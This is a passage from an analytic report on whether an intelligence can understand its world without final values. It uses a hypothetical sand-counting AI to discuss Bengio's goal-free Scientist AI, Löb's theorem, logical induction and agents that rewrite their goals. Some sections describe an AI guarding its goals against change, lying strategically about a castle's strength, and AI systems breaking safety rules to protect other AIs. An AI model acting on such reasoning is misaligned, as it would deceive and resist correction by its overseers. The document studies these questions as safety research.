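The card game may not be evidence for this. Its generous decks start with a run of wins. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah removed that feature in 2005, patients with similar injuries chose as well as healthy people. Patients who did badly in the original game may have had trouble unlearning a first impression.

Elliot's life suggests that human decision-making depends on feeling, and good decisions are part of what Bostrom means by intelligence. But recognition requires only knowledge and the ability to reason from it, and Elliot kept both. He acquired that knowledge before his injury, though, so his case can't show that anyone could *learn* without caring. In 1999 Damasio's group described two adults who had been injured before they were 16 months old. Their basic cognitive abilities were normal, but unlike Elliot, they reasoned badly about social and moral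 matters, as if they had never learned about them. Their injuries seem to have impaired their learning about other people much more than their other learning. None of these patients lacked final values altogether; Elliot, for example, presumably still preferred eating to starving.

### Heylighen's argument

Heylighen gives the most detailed recent argument that intelligence requires values. By "values" he means systematic preferences, or criteria by which one option is better than another. He thinks organisms have them because a living thing must constantly rebuild itself, and natural selection eliminated those that could not tell what helped them from what harmed them. The survivors carry internal substitutes for natural selection, which he calls *vicarious selectors*, a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison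 can kill it. The taste is both an evaluation of the berry and a prediction of what eating it would do. Heylighen thinks perception in general combines the two, as when a bat uses echolocation to sort its surroundings into prey, obstacles and free space.

He argues that any intelligence needs a filter like this. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces 30⁶⁰ sequences, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Outside chess, there is no fixed list of moves. An agent that first built a value-neutral model of the world and then evaluated every consequence of every plan would never act. To protect a paperclip factory from all obstacles, it would have to consider termites, sunspots and nesting birds, and then how its remedies interact, since replacing wood with metal to keep out termites, for example, creates a risk of rust.

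On Heylighen's account, language models avoid the problem because they don't search through all these possibilities. They predict which words would plausibly come next, and they learned what is plausible from people who had already decided what was worth writing. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", a model will almost certainly not continue with "a type of motor sport". If asked to design the most productive paperclip factory, it won't suggest human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. It has absorbed knowledge and values from the same sentences, and both affect which words it predicts.

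Yet Heylighen denies that these models want anything for themselves. He calls them *allotelic*, meaning their goals come from people, and contrasts their acquired preferences with the inherent values of organisms. If the electricity failed, a model would stop without trying to restore it. A prompt may lead it to write that it feels anxious, but the network doesn't change, and no trace of the anxiety remains after someone deletes the conversation.

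Heylighen is right that no agent can examine everything, so an intelligence needs a filter. He counts the filter as a value because he defines the word so broadly. A chess program that discards weak moves has systematic preferences among moves, but it doesn't pursue any of them for its own sake. The sand-counter could similarly learn which facts tend to affect a count and leave the rest unexamined, though it would sometimes overlook an obstacle, as people do.

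His example about killing has a similar weakness. To predict what people will write, a model has to represent their values, but also those of villains. If the sentence comes from the murderer in a thriller, "wrong" becomes a less likely continuation. So the text a model is continuing affects which values guide it.

Heylighen's account as a whole gives some support to the possibility of a mind without final values. If language models can tell what is relevant and have no goals of their own, then a system can recognize a good deal about its world without pursuing anything for its own sake. Its sense of relevance would have come from creatures with values, but it wouldn't have to share those values. Similarly, a reader who isn't thirsty can learn where wells are from a map made by thirsty travelers.

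### A scientist without goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators think goals are what make powerful AI dangerous, so they want to build a mind without them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions about it without trying to change it.

They count a system as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in the world to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A forecaster that learns from a standard logarithmic score has no such preference, in their view, because the score favors whatever best fits the evidence. Suppose storms come on one day in three, and every day the forecaster announces the same probability q of a storm. Its average score is

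S(q) = 1/3 × log q + 2/3 × log(1 − q)

This is highest when q = 1/3, the true frequency. But if the forecaster's trainers count stormy days double, the first term becomes 2/3 × log q and the best announcement rises to 1/2, so the forecaster will exaggerate the risk of storms. Bengio and colleagues would say that the extra weight gives the forecaster a preference, whereas with equal weights the facts alone determine the best answer.

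The Scientist AI would have two parts. A *world model* would generate theories and, much like AIXI, favor short ones that fit the data. An *inference machine*, a neural network, would answer questions by approximating the weighted average of the theories' predictions. With unlimited computing power, each question would have only one correct answer given the data and the theories' initial weights, so the system could not choose an answer for its effects.

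Bengio and colleagues also describe a constraint, limited computing power, that could partly replace Heylighen's values in determining what is relevant. In principle, quantum physics applies to a frog, but no machine with that limit could use it to predict what the frog will do. The inference machine would come to rely on chemistry for large molecules and on biology for frogs, because those theories give good predictions with less computation. It would ignore the frog's individual electrons without needing to care about frogs. People would still partly determine what is relevant, because they would choose the topics the machine trains on, and it would also neglect theories that don't help with those topics.

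A second difficulty is that human text is full of human goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes converting most of this text into statements about who claimed what. If a blog post says that a volcano will erupt, the system takes as fact only that the author made this claim on that date, and it estimates the probability of the eruption. The sentence "I must survive" likewise becomes evidence about the person who wrote it. Training would also be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that the effects of the system's answers could not influence its training.

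Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, such training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous system. Harmful plans would pass a safety check based on the predictor's own forecasts only if the predictor underestimated harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Suppose this would take 20 wrong answers, and each answer has a one in ten chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of all 20 occurring together is one in 10²⁰. The argument assumes that nothing pushes the errors in the same direction, but a drive picked up from human text could do so. Converting the text properly is therefore crucial, but so far they have only listed the requirements the conversion must meet and have not given a finished algorithm.

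The theorem is also about danger, so it does not rule out harmless goals. A predictor with a hidden goal of contemplating prime numbers, for example, might never hurt anyone. The better reason to expect a Scientist AI to have no final values is that nothing in its training would reward it for making anything happen.

### Base models as a test case

Base models, language models trained only to predict text, may be the closest thing we have to an intelligence without goals. Bengio and colleagues hold that these models are not goal-directed, and that developers typically give them goals through further training.

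According to Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin argued in 2022 that systems trained purely by supervised learning cannot have goals. In supervised learning, trainers show a system inputs paired with the right outputs, and it learns to produce those outputs. Butlin contrasts this with reinforcement learning, in which a system gets credit for how its outputs affect what happens later. A machine that learned by reinforcement to count sand might cross a bare stretch of rock because crossing rock had led it to a rich beach before. A machine that learned from examples to label photographs of the beach as wet or dry would never have got credit for making the beach drier. A base model learns in much the same way as the photograph labeler, since training scores each of its predictions against the word that came next.

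A base model can also continue a text about cosmology in very different moods. It will probably write with wonder if the text is a letter by an astronomer who loves her subject, and with boredom if it is the diary of a student cramming for an exam. It draws on the same knowledge of cosmology both times, but the attitude depends on the character. This is roughly what we should expect of a system that recognizes the structure of its world without valuing it.

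Dreyfus and Haugeland would deny that a base model understands anything. If they are right, it is not an example of recognition. By the less demanding definition used in this report, it recognizes at least some things, since a capable model given a tide table can write when the flats will be dry.

The other reason is that an imitated drive may amount to a real one. Bengio and colleagues think that learning to imitate human writing plausibly leads a model to imitate human drives. *AI Safety* (2026), which recommends the Scientist AI as part of a larger safety system, suggests that such imitation could explain why some AI systems have broken safety rules to protect other AIs. If a program carries out whatever a base model writes as an ambitious character, the whole system will act ambitiously. But the ambition comes from the text and will disappear if somebody replaces it, unless training has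 also given the model a stable ambition of its own. Researchers have to measure whether trained models have stable values.

### Is accuracy a final value?

Training a base model only for accuracy does not show that accuracy is its final value. A training objective explains how a system came to behave as it does, but what the system pursues can differ from that objective. For example, evolution favored people who had many surviving children, yet many people use contraception.

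Self-fulfilling forecasts can distinguish a system that values accuracy from one that merely predicts accurately. Suppose a forecaster is so influential that whatever probability it announces for a bank run becomes the true probability. Announcing 50 percent would be correct, and so would announcing 99 percent, but the average logarithmic score is about −0.69 in the first case and −0.06 in the second. A forecaster that pursued a high score would therefore avoid 50 percent and announce either 99 percent, making a run almost certain, or 1 percent, making it very unlikely. A system that learned only from records of past events never gained anything by influencing them, so its training gives us no reason to expect this behavior. Observing it would be good evidence that accuracy had become a final goal, as it is for Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeker. To prevent it, Bengio and colleagues suggest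 asking the Scientist AI what would happen in an imagined world that its answer could not affect.

The same reply applies to standards of relevance. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defined a *fridgeon* as any particle at a time when his refrigerator is switched on. When he switches it off, every particle in the universe stops being a fridgeon, so a robot that kept track of fridgeons would have to record an astronomical number of changes. Observation alone gives the robot no reason to ignore them. A preference for short theories might, but only if the theories are written in a language in which "fridgeon" isn't a basic word, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the language is an important question. Every learner therefore needs some bias that it didn't get from its data. We can call this bias a value, as philosophers of science do when they call simplicity an epistemic value. But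 a machine can sort letters by postcode without wanting them sorted, and a system can likewise favor simple theories without trying to make its world simpler or seeking out simple things to think about.

A mind that nobody asks anything is a harder case. If it had a flat utility function, it would have no reason to think about tides rather than fridgeons, or to think at all. Its makers could build in a routine that chose topics without the mind valuing any of them. If the routine chose at random, the mind would face Heylighen's explosion of possibilities and probably discover very little. So if a mind can understand a great deal without having final values, the most likely examples are minds that get their questions or training material from somebody else.

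### Which values would be enough

Even if these arguments are wrong and nothing can understand its world without valuing something for its own sake, it does not follow that an intelligence must value the ultimate structure of that world. Enactivists require a being to have a stake in its own survival. A sand-counter that had to find its own energy and repair its own body could meet this requirement. It would value staying alive and counting sand, and would use physics to do both. Heylighen's argument requires values rich enough to guide attention in everyday life, such as safety and comfort, but many people have those values without being interested in Gödel's theorems.

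According to Dung, a critic of the orthogonality thesis has to show that a system either can't have or can't learn certain abilities without particular final goals. He thinks current methods offer some evidence against this, because engineers can use reinforcement learning to train a system on almost any reward, provided the reward isn't too rare. For example, some systems have become very good at collecting points in video games by moving in circles forever. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks from just any reward. Perhaps counting sand on one island is too narrow a task to teach a system cosmology. But even if a mind needed curiosity to learn cosmology, it might not need curiosity to retain that knowledge. Elliot, for example, kept his knowledge after losing much of what he had once felt about the world.

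Haugeland's requirement that a thinker be committed to getting things right comes closest to making ultimate structure something every thinker must value, because the commitment applies to the laws of physics as much as to the tides. A sand-counter with this commitment would be dissatisfied with a false belief about a distant galaxy, even if the belief could never affect its count. But it could remove the error by deleting the belief, so wanting to avoid errors is different from wanting to know. The sand-counter could correct its physics whenever it found a mistake and then return to counting, with no wish to learn more physics.

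## What an intelligence can know of its own foundations and limits

The sand-counter can correct its physics by comparing its predictions with what its cameras show. Correcting its model of itself is harder, because that model is part of the system it describes, and the sand-counter has to check its reasoning using that same reasoning. The example assumed that the sand-counter had read its code and found the theorems that describe its limits. If no agent could accurately represent facts like these, it would be pointless to ask whether an agent could know them and not care.

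### AIXI's blind spot

AIXI, the ideal reward-maximizer, predicts extremely well but cannot model itself. It considers every world that a computer program could generate, but no program can compute AIXI's own choices, so none of those worlds contains AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes what happens when two such agents meet. Each is part of the other's world, so neither considers the true world, and theorems that require the true world to be among an agent's hypotheses no longer apply.

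In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating him. AIXI assumes that nothing in the world can overwrite its procedure for choosing actions. A sand-counting AIXI could predict exactly when a wave would reach the shed housing its processor and still expect to keep choosing actions after the wave had wrecked the processor.

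Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that AIXI predicts almost as well as any program could, even if no program generates the world. If a hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/1,024, AIXI's total loss exceeds that hypothesis's by at most 10 bits, the same as the loss from guessing at ten coin flips that the hypothesis got right. But recognition requires an accurate representation as well as good predictions. When every hypothesis is false, an agent's credences may swing between them forever, and its estimates of hidden causes may be badly wrong.

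The most direct repair is to let AIXI predict its own actions the same way it predicts everything else. Wyeth and Hutter prove that this can fail even in a very simple world. Suppose a lamp lights up whenever the agent presses a switch and stays dark otherwise. For some sequences of presses, the agent never reliably learns this pattern. But no program could produce those sequences, and the agent's own choices might never produce them either, so it may do well in practice.

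Wyeth and Hutter prefer a repair from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that uses a *reflective oracle*. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle can also answer questions about machines that consult it, and it answers at random when any definite answer would make itself false. A version of AIXI with this device can include agents like itself among its hypotheses. This version still needs unlimited computation, so it does not show that an agent we could build would understand itself.

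### Smaller than the world

Demski and Garrabrant contrast two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change and is made of the same material as the rest of it. An exact model of that world would include an exact model of Emmy, which would be as big as she is and leave no room for anything else. The sand-counter is in Emmy's position, so it can't understand itself completely if that means modeling every detail of itself.

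But a short description can specify a very large thing. A program can refer to its own complete source code through a standard trick called quining. Demski and Garrabrant also note that an agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and the starting conditions but be able to work out the consequences only roughly. The sand-counter could therefore have an exact copy of its own code without knowing what that code will make it do next week. This is enough for the example, because ultimate structure includes the basic laws and what the agent runs on, but not everything that follows from them.

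An agent's predictions about itself can also fail because they affect what it does. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a similar problem for someone mapping an unfinished road, whose builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong. No map of that road can be accurate, however detailed it is.

### What a theory cannot prove about itself

Suppose the sand-counter proves theorems in a theory T, which has a fixed list of axioms and is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. We write □P for "T proves P" and ⊥ for a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. T is *consistent* if it does not prove ⊥, written ¬□⊥. Proofs are strings of symbols, and numbers can encode strings, so statements about what T proves can be written in T itself.

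*Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* is that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency:

If T is consistent, T does not prove ¬□⊥.

*Löb's theorem*, from 1955, is about a theory's trust in its own proofs:

If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. By Löb's theorem, T can prove the statement "If T proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if T can also prove the conjecture itself. This holds even though the statement seems modest enough that it should be provable in T whether or not anyone has a proof of the conjecture.

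Gödel's theorem follows if we let P be ⊥. Since a contradiction is never true, □⊥ → ⊥ amounts to ¬□⊥, the claim that T is consistent. If T proved this, by Löb's theorem it would also prove ⊥ and so be inconsistent.

The sand-counter can still recognize this limit. T can prove Gödel's theorem that if T is consistent, T does not prove its own consistency. But assuming T is consistent, the sand-counter can't prove in T that it is.

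Löb's theorem can also turn self-knowledge into a trap. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, a program that wants only money can take $5 or $10. It first searches for a proof of how much it would get for each choice. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 pays more, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Now consider this statement:

P: If the program takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing.

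1. Suppose P has a proof. Given enough time, the program finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true. The second half is true as well, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, and the program did not take the $10.
3. So if P has a proof, P is true. The program's own theory can prove this.
4. By Löb's theorem, P therefore has a proof, and the program takes the $5.

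The reasoning is valid, and thinking for longer doesn't help. An agent that can prove what it will do has no good way to work out what would happen if it did something else. Knowing its own code could lead a sand-counter built like this to pick the worse beach.

### The obstacle to trusting a successor

The sand-counter may want to build a better version of itself. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of similar agents with similar goals, in a pattern that repeats like tiles on a floor. The most straightforward way to formalize this fails because of Löb's theorem.

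Suppose the sand-counter acts only after proving in T that the action won't damage the count. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and also reasons in T, so it must first prove that the successor's actions won't damage the count. It knows that the successor will dredge the lagoon, for example, only if T proves that dredging is safe. To conclude that dredging is safe whenever the successor does it, the sand-counter must prove in T that if T proves dredging is safe, then dredging is safe. This statement has the form □P → P, so T can prove it only if T already proves that dredging is safe. The sand-counter would therefore have to check every possible action in advance, which would leave it little reason to build a successor.

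The sand-counter could add □P → P to its axioms for every P, where □ still means provability in T. It could then trust a successor that reasons in T, but not one that reasons in the new, stronger theory. (If the added axioms were about provability in the new theory itself, that theory would prove everything, by Löb's theorem, and so be inconsistent.) Each successor would therefore need a weaker theory than its builder's, although successors were meant to be more capable.

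Trusting a successor for no reason also causes problems. Demski and Garrabrant describe agents that put a task off forever because they trust their later selves to do it. If the sand-counter has to clean its sensors once, but every day trusts tomorrow's version to do it, the sensors stay dirty. It needs a good reason to trust its successor without predicting exactly what the successor will do, much as someone visiting a new city plans a route but not each step.

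Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this and sketches results for agents that maximize expected utility. It defines one agent as trusting another if, given the chance to modify the other agent, it would not prefer to do so. The simplest result is about an agent that decides in advance what to do in every situation. For any plan in which the agent rewrites itself, there is another that leads to the same outward behavior without the rewriting. If only behavior affects the outcome, the two plans are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

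The three find this result unsatisfying because an agent that decides everything at once has no separate later self to trust. But agents that decide one situation at a time can fail to coordinate with themselves. Suppose such an agent presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to press red, it will press red too, so it can end up with $5 instead of $10. Demski and colleagues prove a result for these agents by assuming that no such problems arise, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable."

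### Credences beyond proof

An agent can assign a probability to a statement it can't prove, but ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about mathematics. Suppose the sand-counter hasn't worked out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If it is a 7, that follows from 1 + 1 = 2, because a mathematical truth follows from anything. Probability theory requires an agent to be at least as confident of a consequence as of what it follows from, so the sand-counter would have to be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

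*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that avoids this problem by treating credences as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents represents a credence of 0.1. Each day a slow process publishes more theorems, and imaginary traders, all fairly fast programs, buy and sell shares. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount of money. The paper calls any reasoner whose credences meet this condition a *logical inductor*.

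Suppose shares in "this digit of π is a 7" kept selling for 30 cents, even for late digits that nobody can compute in time. Only about one in ten of these shares would pay out, so a trader could get rich by selling them. To prevent this, the price has to approach 10 cents long before anyone computes the digits.

A similar argument covers sentences that T can neither prove nor refute. Suppose a trader starts with $1 and spends 50 cents on a share when the price falls below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when the price falls below 25 cents, and so on. If the price kept falling toward zero, the trader would end up with an unlimited number of shares for no more than $1. Since T can't refute the sentence, those shares could each be worth $1, so the trader's possible profit would be unlimited. The condition on profits rules this out, so the price must settle above zero. The same argument applied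 to the sentence's negation shows that the price must settle below $1.

This works only because a share can have value without a proof. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a market paying out only on proofs would just predict which sentences are provable. Garrabrant and colleagues instead value shares by what they would be worth in each possible world that the published theorems have not ruled out.

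T's consistency is a sentence of this kind, so if the sand-counter were a logical inductor, its credence in T's consistency would settle somewhere between 0 and 1. But it would become nearly certain that no proof up to a given length contains a contradiction, even if that length grew extremely fast from day to day, and in practice this is most of what anyone wants from consistency.

A logical inductor also has credences about its own credences. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a friend with a brain scanner who asks how likely you think it is that "you will assign probability <80% to this claim at precisely 10am tomorrow". If you are confident either way at 10am, you will be wrong. Given a series of such claims, a logical inductor learns to assign them credences so close to 80 percent that no fast trader can predict whether they will fall above or below it.

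Its expectations about its future credences also become reasonable. If it expects to have a credence of 0.9 in a sentence next week, it learns to move to 0.9 now. Roughly, if it supposes that its later credence in a sentence will be above 0.7, its current credence in that sentence, given the supposition, is at least about 0.7. The exception is paradoxical sentences, about which it can expect its later self to be wrong. So it trusts its later self without having to prove that self reliable.

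A logical inductor's guarantees hold only in the long run. Someone could replace all of its credences with nonsense on the 23rd day, and it would still meet the definition of a logical inductor. The algorithm is also far too slow to use.

The model is still useful for question 2, whether an intelligence could have no final values. A logical inductor has no utility function and takes no actions, and its traders' profits only serve to set its credences. Yet it would come to represent its own limits and beliefs accurately, and to reason with those representations. This suggests that self-knowledge doesn't require a goal. But the algorithm doesn't choose what to think about, which is one reason it is so inefficient. This fits the earlier conclusion that a mind without goals has to get its questions from somewhere else.

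### Simulations and starting assumptions

The sand-counter might also suspect that Boracay, the sea and its own processor are all part of a program on somebody else's computer. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that an AI might be in a simulation. If this *simulation hypothesis* is true, it is a fact about ultimate structure, because everything else in the sand-counter's world depends on it. A good enough simulation would look just like an unsimulated island from the inside, so no observation could rule out the hypothesis.

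One difference is that whoever runs a simulation can stop it. The mathematics of AIXI can represent this. In the framework Wyeth and Hutter use, the probabilities of all the ways a history might continue can add up to less than 1, because the history might end. If there is a 10 percent chance that somebody stops the simulation tonight, the probabilities of everything the sand-counter might see tomorrow add up to 0.9.

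Every agent starts from some assumptions that it can't justify without using them. A learner that expects the future to resemble the past can point out that this has worked so far, but that is a reason to continue only if the future will resemble the past. AIXI's preference for short programs depends on a similar assumption, the choice of programming language. A hypothesis that takes 10 bits to write in one language and 110 in another starts with 2^100 times more weight in the first.

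Enough evidence, such as 100 correct predictions of fair coin flips, can eventually outweigh a difference like that. But the sand-counter has to act before it has all the evidence. It could learn which language its programmers chose and work out what it would have believed if they had chosen another. If it then tried to decide which language was best, it would have to rely on credences it got from the language they chose.

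### Facts that contain no value terms

Suppose the sand-counter writes down what it has learned about its foundations:

- Its processor is part of the world it models, and it cannot model that world in full detail.
- If T is consistent, T does not prove that T is consistent.
- T does not prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if T proves it.
- Its world may be a simulation that somebody can stop.
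- Its credences depend on a starting assumption that it cannot justify without using it.

None of these sentences contains a term like "good", "ought" or "worth wanting". The sand-counter can believe all of them and use them in inference, which is all that recognition requires. To conclude from them what to pursue, it would need a further premise about what is good or what it wants, and the only such premise it has is about sand.

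Other facts about the sand-counter do mention value, such as "the sand-counter wants to count sand" and, by Demski and colleagues' definition, "the sand-counter trusts its successor". But these only describe what an agent prefers, so a marine biologist with no interest in the count could believe them too.

Even if understanding the limits of proof is good, the sand-counter could know those limits without knowing that understanding them is good. People likewise knew a great deal about water before anyone knew that it was H₂O. Their sentences about water were about H₂O without mentioning hydrogen, and a sentence can be about something valuable without containing a word for value. A person who is upset to learn that the world might be a simulation presumably already wanted something that this would threaten, such as for other people to be real. The sand-counter has no such wish, and if simulated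 grains satisfy its goal, being in a simulation would not threaten that goal either.

### What a deep fact is worth

Such facts can still matter to the sand-counter as means, as the tide table did. Written as a formula, the value of information, or what an agent can expect to gain by learning a fact before it chooses, is

VOI = Σ(s) p(s) × max(a) u(a, s) − max(a) Σ(s) p(s) × u(a, s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, a is an available act, p(s) is the agent's credence in s, and u(a, s) is the utility of a in s. The agent picks the best act for each state in the first part of the formula, but has to pick one act for all states in the second.

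Suppose the sand-counter is sure that it lives in a simulation and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the simulation will stop early. A slow, careful count yields 100 grains, but only if the sand-counter has time to finish. A fast count misses many grains but will be finished even if the simulation stops early.

| | Simulation continues (90%) | Simulation stops early (10%) | Expected grains |
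|---|---|---|---|
| Slow count | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Fast count | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Without further information, the sand-counter should count slowly and expect 90 grains. If it could learn in advance whether the simulation will stop early, it would count fast when the simulation was going to stop early and slowly otherwise. Its expected count would then be 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 60 = 96 grains, so the information is worth 96 − 90 = 6 grains.

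The value of knowing in advance depends on how uncertain the sand-counter is. If the chance of an early stop were 40 percent, the two counts would be equally good, and knowing in advance would be worth 24 grains, the most it can be worth in this example. If the sand-counter were certain either way, knowing in advance would be worth nothing.

A clue about an early stop may be worth much less than knowing for certain whether one is coming. Suppose the sky flickers 80 percent of the time before an early stop and 10 percent of the time otherwise. After a flicker, the sand-counter's credence in an early stop rises from 10 percent to about 47 percent, so it switches to the fast count. Watching for flickers raises its expected count by 1.2 grains, from 90 to 91.2. If the sky instead flickered 20 percent of the time when no early stop was coming, a flicker would raise its credence only to about 31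 percent. The sand-counter would then count slowly whether or not it saw a flicker, so watching the sky would add nothing to its expected count, even though a flicker would still be evidence of an early stop.

Some deep facts may change none of the sand-counter's choices and so be worth nothing to it. One example may be whether the simulators themselves live in a simulation. The location of the sand-counter's processor may matter a great deal if it is in a shed near the water, since the sand-counter would want to move it. But Bostrom notes that software agents that can easily switch bodies or copy themselves exactly may have little reason to preserve a particular physical object. A sand-counter with good backups might not need to know where the shed is.

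Even Gödel's theorem could help the sand-counter count more grains. Suppose a cautious programmer made it spend an hour each night searching for a proof in T that T is consistent, when it could have counted 5 more grains in that time. Once the sand-counter understands the theorem, it knows that the search can succeed only if T is inconsistent, in which case the proof would be worthless. If it can drop the search, it can use the hour to count those 5 grains.

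The formula above would not give this result, because it assumes an agent that already knows every consequence of its beliefs. Such an agent never learns a theorem, so proving one has no value to it. Demski and Garrabrant's Alexei is like this, since he gathers information only to find out which game he is playing, not to change how he thinks. A realistic sand-counter has to decide whether a theorem is worth proving before it knows what the theorem implies. Garrabrant and colleagues note that Savage asked in 1967 for a version of probability theory that accounts for the effort of thinking, and their algorithm does not provide one.

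This makes it harder to tell whether an agent values a deep fact for its own sake. In the example with the two counts, if an agent with the credences and utilities in the table gave up 10 grains to learn when the simulation would stop, it would be giving up 4 more than the information was worth as a means. That would suggest it also wanted to know for some other reason. But an agent that spent too long proving a theorem might have overestimated how useful the theorem would be for counting sand.

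## Whether new knowledge changes an agent's final goals

So far we have assumed that the sand-counter's goal stayed the same as it learned physics, read its own code and worked out what it cannot prove. But an agent that can read its code can probably edit it too, and something it learns might change what it wants or leave it unsure what "sand" means.

### Why an agent would keep its goal

Bostrom argues that an agent normally has a reason to protect its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. Suppose the sand-counter could rewrite itself to love astronomy. It predicts that it would then spend most nights at a telescope and count 3 million grains a year instead of 300 million. Its future self would be happy with the change, but the sand-counter declines because it makes the decision while it still wants to count grains. The argument covers only final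 goals, so the sand-counter will still drop the subgoal of searching the dunes as soon as it finds a better beach.

An agent will reliably keep its final goal only if it judges the future by that goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) compares three kinds of agent that can change their own utility functions. A *hedonistic* agent judges each future by the utility function it will have at that time. If its goal were to count grains of sand, it would accept a rewrite that gave every outcome the utility of a billion counted grains, and it might never count again. An *ignorant* agent judges by its present utility function but predicts as if it could not change itself, so it may alter its goal by accident, perhaps while clearing disk space. The power to self-modify is harmless only in a *realistic* agent, which judges by its present utility function and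 also foresees how a rewrite would change its behavior.

Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent might still change a final goal on purpose:

- Other agents can see its goals, and a different goal would make a better impression on them. An agent that nobody trusts might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal.
- Other agents have preferences about its goals, and it wants to satisfy or frustrate those preferences.
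- It already has a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming the kind of agent that compassion moves.
- Part of its utility function costs more to store than it is likely to be worth. The sand-counter might delete a long clause about what to do if an earthquake splits the island.

In a footnote he adds the case of an agent that treats its own choices as evidence about similar agents elsewhere. It might adopt a goal of helping them, since this would be evidence that they had adopted a goal of helping it. But it could get the same result by acting as if it had that goal.

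Bostrom also discusses people who decide to have a child and expect to love the child for its own sake, even though they may not particularly like children now. One explanation is that they already want to become people who care about someone else in that way. In cases like these, people have reason to adopt the new goal because it serves one they already have, and knowledge only helps them see what the change would achieve.

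### Changing a goal to win trust

In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop Bostrom's point about impressions into a counterexample. They think an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would usually change its utility function only if it expects to do better by its *old* utility function, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

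The example of a promise also works on Boracay. Suppose the sand-counter offers a village some of its electricity if the villagers let its machines cross their reef. Once the machines are across, it gains nothing by handing over the electricity. The villagers foresee this and refuse. If it visibly rewrites itself so that breaking a promise would be worse for it than losing the electricity, they agree, and it counts more sand than it otherwise could have.

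Total honesty can be a mistake, however. Miller and colleagues imagine an AGI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave the castle alone if it knows the castle is strong, destroy it if it knows the castle is weak, and only raid the fields if it can't tell. Suppose the AGI loses 2 from a raid and 10 if the castle is destroyed. If everyone knows that the AGI might lie, its announcements carry no information, so it always loses 2. If everyone knows that it cannot lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever that is true, and the attacker will infer from silence that the castle is weak. The AGI then loses nothing half the time and 10 the other half, for an average loss of 5.

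Which change of goal would benefit an agent therefore depends on subtle points of game theory, which a more intelligent agent would understand better. Miller and colleagues conclude that an AGI's final goals would partly depend on its intelligence. This contradicts what they call the *strong* orthogonality thesis, that in any given environment more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal. It doesn't contradict their *weak* thesis, that each pairing is possible in some environment. Yudkowsky uses the same two names for different claims. His weak thesis is about whether an agent with a given goal is possible, and his strong thesis is about whether building it involves any extra difficulty. A sand-counter that comes to value sand less in order to please its neighbors is not evidence against either.

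The effect also depends on the neighbors' power. An agent much stronger than everyone else has no reason to please them, and Miller and colleagues accept that the full orthogonality thesis holds there. At the other extreme, many AGIs with the same technology compete for scarce resources, fail to coordinate, and die if they fall slightly behind. Each can gain an advantage by giving a little more weight to whatever influences the others, so they all end up giving it nearly all of the weight.

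A series of changes can also end badly by the standards of the original goal. Suppose a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer agree to value both products equally because they expect this to produce more of both. A powerful AGI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its tastes. By their new, mixed goal, the extra thumbtacks are worth more than the lost paperclips, so they agree. The former paperclip maximizer now hates paperclips, although it approved every step. Miller and colleagues suggest that it should have included a condition in its first change forbidding any later change that would be a loss by its original goal.

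Other agents could give the sand-counter a reason to start valuing physics for its own sake. Suppose a society of physicists controls the beaches and admits only machines whose code shows that they have this value. The sand-counter might install that value to get in. It would then place final value on ultimate structure, but because of the physicists' admission policy rather than anything in the physics itself.

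### Sand in a world of fields

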